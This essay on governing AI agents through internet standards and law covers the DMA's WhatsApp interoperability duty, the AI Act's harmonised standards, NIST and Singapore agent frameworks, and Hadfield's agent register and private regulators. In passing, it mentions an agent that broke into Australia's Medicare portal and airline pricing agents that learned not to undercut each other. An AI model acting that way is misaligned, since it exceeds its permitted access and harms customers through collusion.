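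One of his examples is email, whose protocols let anyone run a mail server and exchange messages with every other server. Spam then made running a server much more work, so most people left it to specialists. A large mail service can now seriously harm a small server by rejecting its messages, and the small server's owner has little recourse. Google and Yahoo put the same power to good use when they made bulk senders prove their identity.

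The chat protocol XMPP shows a different problem. It also lets users of one service talk to users of another, but only if both services allow it, and many of the largest do not. WhatsApp began with a modified version of XMPP but did not let its users message people on other services.

Agent protocols leave the same choice open. A shopping site could fully support A2A but accept messages only from its own agents. It could also add so many private extensions that an agent following only the published standard could do little there. Nottingham warns about such extensions and recommends standards that are useful as published and make it easy to switch providers. He doesn't think engineers should refuse to publish a protocol just because somebody could centralize it, since that would rule out nearly every successful internet protocol.

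He sees more promise in law. A legislature can require companies to interoperate, and engineers can supply the specification.

### The law that opened WhatsApp

Article 7 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones that ask, free of charge and without weakening encryption. The rule applies to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger, but the European Commission decided in 2024 not to include Apple's iMessage.

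| From | What the service must support |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Text, images, voice messages, videos and files between two people |
| September 2025 | The same in groups |
| September 2027 | Voice and video calls |

The first results were meagre. In November 2025, 20 months after the duty began, Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to chat with users of BirdyChat and Haiket, two little-known apps. Users had to switch the feature on. Signal and Threema, the rivals best known for privacy, had declined to connect because they feared exposing information about their users to a system they didn't control.

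A small rival has another reason to hesitate before connecting to WhatsApp. Once people can reach WhatsApp users from any app, they can leave WhatsApp more easily, but they also have less reason to persuade their friends to leave. Most Europeans already had WhatsApp installed and could reach nearly everyone with it, so few of them wanted to connect from another app. Because WhatsApp has to connect only with services that request it, the duty has little effect if hardly any do.

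Timing also mattered, because the group the IETF had set up in 2023 to write a common standard for messaging between services had not finished when the duty took effect. Meta therefore designed the interface and wrote the terms on which others could use it. Nottingham had warned that regulators would find specifications elsewhere if engineers didn't provide them, and in this case they came from the company that the law was supposed to open up. This supports his view that standards alone are not enough, and suggests that adding a legal mandate may not be enough either, at least in the first two years.

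Article 7 covers little of what agents do. EU law defines the services covered by the article as services for communication between people, with a person involved on at least one side, so messages between Alice's agent and the airline's agent seem to fall outside it. When Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to bar rival AI assistants starting in January 2026, the authorities used ordinary competition law instead. Italy ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, and the Commission opened an investigation.

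Another part of the Act, which may matter more, requires the makers of dominant operating systems to give rivals the same access to a phone's features as their own products have. In January 2026, the Commission began proceedings to specify how this applies to AI on Android, where Google's Gemini competes with other companies' assistants. If Alice prefers another assistant, such a rule could let it open her calendar or respond to her voice as readily as Gemini does, but it would not require the airline's agent to communicate with her assistant.

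## How can lawmakers use technical standards without fixing the technology too early?

A regulator that tells Google how to open Android to rival assistants has to describe an interface in some detail, although assistants may work quite differently in two years. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Lawmakers can change a new technology easily, but they know too little about its effects to choose the right change. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Once a technology's effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

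The time between these two stages may be short for agent protocols. MCP was only a year old when its maintainers had to keep a weak registration method because existing software relied on it.

Collingridge concluded that decision makers should expect to be wrong and prefer choices they can easily correct. The EU's law on phone chargers is a fairly good example. In 2009, phone makers agreed with the European Commission to move towards micro-USB chargers. A law requiring micro-USB might have held back USB-C, a better connector that appeared in 2014. The EU passed its law only in 2022, when most new phones other than Apple's already used USB-C, and the law lets the Commission update the required connector without new legislation. The requirement may still delay a successor to USB-C, since manufacturers have less reason to develop a connector they aren't yet allowed to use.

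### Four reasons to wait

In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (2025), Nottingham gives four reasons why lawmakers who require a standard before anyone has proved it tend to fail.

Mandating a standard removes the test that voluntary adoption provides, as the US government found when it told agencies to buy OSI products. A mandate also changes companies' incentives while engineers are still writing the standard. A company has little to lose by helping to write a good standard if it can ignore a bad one, but if the law will require it to comply with the result, it has a reason to weaken or delay the text.

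Nottingham's second reason is that engineers decide by consensus, which works when they want roughly the same thing. They are good at weighing technical arguments but have no special skill in settling conflicts between values, so they usually fail to agree on them. The IETF group on AI training preferences has had this difficulty.

The third reason is that countries want different things, while internet standards have to work everywhere. Suppose one country wants every agent to reveal its owner and another protects anonymous browsing. A single protocol could support both, but engineers from the two countries would struggle to agree on the default.

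Finally, using technical standards in law raises the question of who has the right to decide. Nottingham accepts that private engineers change society when they coordinate within the law, but he objects to legislators handing a contentious public decision to a technical body that doesn't represent the public.

He advises lawmakers to say only that an industry standard serving some goal would be useful, and to put a standard into law after the market has adopted it. This won't always work. Somebody has to want to write the standard, the work is slow, and companies that don't take part may later argue, with some justification, that they can't implement it.

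Waiting can also leave design decisions to a powerful company. The EU's requirement that WhatsApp work with other messaging services took effect before engineers had finished a common standard, so Meta designed the interface. Even a proven standard may not solve the problem lawmakers care about. Congress required caller-ID signing only after engineers had built it, but robocalls did not clearly decline.

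Engineers can misjudge the timing even when lawmakers are not involved. Digital Watch's *Internet Standards and Frontier Technologies* (2026) summarises an example that Peter Thomassen, who advises ICANN on security, gave at a European internet governance meeting in May 2026. He argued that supporters of DNSSEC had promoted it about a decade earlier, before the tools to automate it were mature. Operators made mistakes, he said, and DNSSEC got a reputation for being brittle and dangerous.

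Thomassen thought the time had come to promote it, because the IETF had just approved guidance on automation. He also pointed to the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss registries, which give discounts for signed domains and have reached adoption of roughly 50–70%. The discounts don't account for all of this adoption, since some of these registries also automate part of the work. But a registry that has backed the wrong technology can easily correct the mistake by ending the discount. The official messages from the meeting, EuroDIG's *Internet Standards and Frontier Technologies* (2026), suggest using government purchasing in a similar way.

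### A forum between lawmakers and engineers

Even a proven standard leaves open how to apply it. If a law required secure email, somebody would still have to decide which of the existing standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, a company needs, with what settings and by what date. Nottingham proposes a separate body for this, which he calls a "configuration layer". It would choose among existing technologies to meet a goal set by lawmakers, but could not change the goal or invent new technology.

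The European Commission is trying this with EU cybersecurity rules from 2024. The rules require cloud providers, search engines, online marketplaces and some other companies to move to the latest network protocols, use modern email standards, and follow good practice on domain name and routing security, but they don't specify which RFCs count. According to the European Commission (2025), its Multi-Stakeholder Forum on Internet Standards Deployment will identify the relevant standards, describe how to install them and set suitable timeframes.

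Network operators were sceptical when officials presented the plan to them in May 2025. According to the minutes published by RIPE (2025), which brings together European network operators, Lars Liman of the Swedish company Netnod said there were already too many such groups. He asked who would pay and warned that operators outside the EU might face conflicting demands from their own regulators. One official replied that many companies needed comprehensive guidelines and that the planned forum might resolve contradictions between existing standards.

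The timetable has already slipped. In May 2025, officials planned to start in September and publish final guidelines by mid-2027. By November, they planned to start in January 2026 and publish within two years, which could mean early 2028.

The forum had met by April 2026. That month, a participant presented highlights of its meetings to a group that tests internet standards, according to a post by internet_nl, a Dutch standards platform. His company, sys4 (2026), sent three experts to the forum and expected some companies to disagree with their recommendations for economic reasons, as they had for more than 10 years. At least some experts have therefore taken part, which had been in doubt. Whether companies follow the guidelines will not be clear until they are published, at the earliest.

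A similar forum for AI agents could now recommend, for example, how long an agent's token should last or which logs a booking company should keep. But the forum can only choose among settings that exist. If Alice cancels her trip and the cancellation has to pass through three companies' agents, no widely used standard specifies how they should pass it on, so the forum would have no setting to recommend.

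### How the EU turns standards into law

The EU's AI Act states general requirements, and the Commission asks European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC working together, to work out the details. The EU also uses this arrangement, which predates the Act, for products such as toys and lifts.

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants, one of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number or test. CEN and CENELEC are supposed to write a standard that explains how to measure accuracy. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a *harmonised standard*. A company that follows it then gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities assume the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence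 that it doesn't. The company may use another method, but then it has to convince the authorities that the method is good enough. The standard is therefore voluntary in law, but following it will be much cheaper for most companies.

This fits Collingridge's advice, because engineers can revise a standard without reopening the Act. But companies lack a clear target when the standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. That October, they agreed to let small groups finish several delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on a standard if an earlier vote had gone well. This saves time, but it gives up some of the consensus that is supposed to justify using standards bodies.

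In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the duties would move from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. Both sets of duties would start earlier if the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready.

Delaying a law until its technical standards are finished seems fair to companies that would otherwise have to guess how to comply. It also rewards slow drafting, because some of those companies have employees on the committees that write the standards. Setting a final date for the law to take effect limits how much they can gain from delay.

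### What the rules ask of interacting agents

The AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, so it probably wouldn't treat Alice's ticket-buying agent as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise from contact with people or other systems. This could cover a hiring system that applicants' agents try to influence. But the company selling the system has to assess it before sale and can't test it against agents that don't exist yet.

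The United States has no equivalent law, and its AI Agent Standards Initiative places no requirements on companies. NIST launched the initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and voluntary guidelines. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes research into identity systems for interactions between agents, and agent security tests to inform protocol designers and buyers. NIST first asked for comments on agent security and on its identity paper, and planned meetings with particular industries. The most concrete results since then concern identity, and include October's design tenets.

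The initiative also aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". That may be a reasonable goal for an American agency, but it is awkward for protocols that Chinese and European companies also have to adopt. It is a good example of the national differences that worry Nottingham.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026. The framework, which is also voluntary, advises companies to limit what each agent can reach, give agents identities that can be traced to somebody responsible, and keep people accountable for what the agents do. It also recommends testing agents together as well as separately.

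| | EU AI Act | NIST initiative | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the detail** | CEN and CENELEC | Mostly industry, with guidelines from NIST | A government agency |
| **Is it binding?** | The law is, the standards are not | No | No |
| **What it asks about interaction** | High-risk systems must cope with errors from contact with other systems | Nothing yet, but NIST funds research | Test agents together as well as separately |

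Singapore's advice comes closest to addressing the problem, but a company can follow it fully only for agents it controls. For example, it can't make a competitor submit a pricing agent for joint testing.

Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that standards are especially useful when several companies build an AI system together, because standards settle which company handles which function. They should help when one company supplies the model behind Alice's agent, another supplies the booking tools and a third handles the payments, since all three want the purchase to work. They help less when two airlines' agents have learned not to undercut each other.

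### When technical detail decides people's rights

A standard for screening job applicants would have to specify how much worse one group may do than another before a test counts as unfair. US agencies set such a threshold in their 1978 guidelines, which treat a hiring test as suspect if any group's pass rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. If 50% of men pass and 35% of women do, the ratio is 70%, and the employer may have to show that the test predicts who will do the job well. Had the agencies chosen 65%, the same test would not have been suspect, so choosing the threshold means deciding how much inequality the law will tolerate.

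Critics of the EU's arrangement object that it leaves such choices to technical committees. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge argue that the arrangement assumes a neat division between politics and technical detail that doesn't exist. They studied the bodies writing AI standards, interviewed people involved, and found that the Commission has acknowledged intervening in exceptional ways, even taking part in working group discussions, particularly about fundamental rights. Someone answerable to elected governments should probably be in those discussions. But the more the Commission steers a standard, the less it can rely on the standards body's independence, and Hennessy and Mügge warn that its interventions could damage trust in European standards generally.

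Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that, for now, the committees aren't deciding these things either. Where no standard exists, each company decides for itself what compliance means and writes it down. When somebody is harmed and sues, the company's documents may be the only detailed account of what the law required. The article gives the example of an agency that screens benefit claims for fraud with no standard for how many innocent people the software may flag. In the Netherlands, tax officials used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and there was no outside benchmark that could have forced them to correct it earlier.

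Leaving the detail for later can also stop a law from passing. Canada's proposed AI act, which died in 2025, defined high-impact systems and harm only in general terms and left the rest to regulations that a government department would write. Companies, unions and academics all complained that they couldn't judge the act because its real rules didn't exist yet.

Just Security recommends that lawyers and engineers draft such rules together from the start. It also suggests testing whether a regulator can use a rule to judge a company by something other than the company's own choices. "Appropriate accuracy" fails this test, while the 80% threshold passes, whether or not 80% is the right number.

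### The case for standards as second best

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private, voluntary standards as the best realistic option for governing AI. They concede that companies may capture the process, that standards aren't binding and that the public has less say than it would in a legislature. But they object to comparing standards with an ideal regulator that is democratic, expert, fast and cheap at once. No such regulator exists, partly because these qualities conflict. Consulting the public takes time, for example, and the people who understand a system best often work for the company that sells it.

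Mueller and Yoo argue that standards draw on more expertise, adapt faster and cross borders more easily than ordinary regulation. Because adoption is voluntary, several standards can compete, and companies can learn which works best. Mueller and Yoo think good procedures and some government support can keep the drawbacks under control.

Defenders of voluntary standards are right that critics should compare standards with real alternatives. The EU's late standards count against their claim about speed, although they might fairly reply that CEN and CENELEC were working to a government's order rather than through a voluntary process. A larger problem is that their argument covers AI standards in general, while internet standards worked much better for some problems than for others. Voluntary standards did very well with message formats but badly with filters for forged traffic, which mostly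 protect people other than those who install them. Faster drafting would not have changed that. Many of the rights at stake in the AI Act raise a similar problem, because the customer who buys the software is not the applicant it wrongly rejects.

### A register of agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules for AI. She suggests that they first build the institutions that would let them write and enforce rules later, including a register.

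States already register companies, so anyone suing one can look up its legal address and the person who accepts court papers. Hadfield wants something similar for AI agents that trade with little supervision. Under such a system, the booking agent would have to register before doing business, and the register would link it to a person or company. Before selling it a ticket, the airline would have to check that the registration was valid or risk a penalty, as employers do if they don't check that a new employee has permission to work.

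Because of this duty, a register could work as an off-switch. If the booking agent kept taking money for flights that didn't exist, the government could suspend its registration, and the law would require every airline to stop dealing with it. The government wouldn't need to find the agent's operator or win a case in a foreign court. US phone companies already follow a similar rule, under which they may accept calls only from companies listed in the FCC's database.

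A register of agents is appealing partly because lawmakers need little advance knowledge to require one. They can do so before deciding who should be liable when an agent causes harm, or whether agents should ever be legal persons that can own property and be sued. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses legal personhood for agents and notes that identity and registration systems for them are still missing.

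Blycha and colleagues describe a related proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, in which agents could be registered at different levels. A basic registration would only give the agent an identifier. A fuller one would record its purpose, its permissions and who is responsible for it, and would give the company legal protections to encourage registration. Blycha and colleagues also note that the EU has taken a first step by requiring providers to register some high-risk AI systems.

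Hadfield proposes that developers of the most advanced models also register, and tell the government in confidence how they trained each model, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. This proposal most directly addresses Collingridge's problem, because it gives officials some of the knowledge they lack when a technology is new.

The off-switch works only on agents that need somebody else's cooperation, so it would not have stopped the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The airline may also be unable to tell an assistant working inside the user's own browser from an ordinary customer. If the government suspends an agent by mistake, it could shut down an honest business within minutes, so the operator would need a very quick appeal.

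### Regulators that compete for customers

Under Hadfield's other proposal, which she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, governments would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to work out how companies should achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements. If a regulator's methods failed to deliver the outcome, the government could suspend or cancel its licence.

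Hadfield compares her scheme with FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under SEC supervision, though FINRA has no competitors. Competition matters in her scheme because nobody yet knows how to test AI systems well, and it would give private regulators a reason to invest in better and cheaper methods. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, a version of the scheme reached California's legislature as SB 813, a bill that would have shielded complying companies from some liability.

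One risk is that AI companies will choose whichever private regulator asks least of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose bonds they rated, and gave top grades to many mortgage bonds that later failed. Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator could lose its licence, and with it all its business. The rating agencies were in a different position, because US law did not let the government judge their methods. She also argues that public regulators are vulnerable to industry pressure through campaign donations, officials who hope for industry jobs, and small budgets, so the risk with private regulators is probably no higher.

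Hadfield writes that the integrity of the model "rests entirely" on whether the government can tell a good regulator from a bad one. She thinks this is easier than regulating AI companies directly. There would be fewer regulators to watch, they would have to hand over whatever data the government demanded, and each would be happy to report a competitor that cheated. Officials could also judge results without understanding the methods behind them.

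This last point holds for common failures but not for rare ones. Suppose the government requires shopping agents to make fewer than one wrong purchase in 1,000. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of making 3,000 purchases without an error, so 3,000 clean purchases are good evidence that an agent meets the target. A busy agent could make that many in a day. Now suppose the required outcome is no more than one market crash every 20 years. By the same arithmetic, officials would need about 60 years without a crash to have equally good evidence. They can't wait that long, so they would have to judge the regulator's testing methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

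The threat of cancelling a regulator's licence is also weaker if that regulator has most of the customers, because cancelling it would leave much of the industry unsupervised overnight. Hadfield wants rules that make it easy for companies to switch regulators. The government might also remove a large regulator in stages, as browser makers did when they gradually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

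Interacting agents raise a further problem, because each private regulator is responsible only for its own customers. Suppose the two airlines on Alice's route hire different regulators. Each regulator examines its own customer's pricing agent and finds nothing wrong. Neither has the right to test the other airline's agent, or much reason to ask. The government could set an outcome for the whole route, such as a limit on how far fares rise above costs, but if fares exceeded it, the government would still have to decide which regulator had failed.
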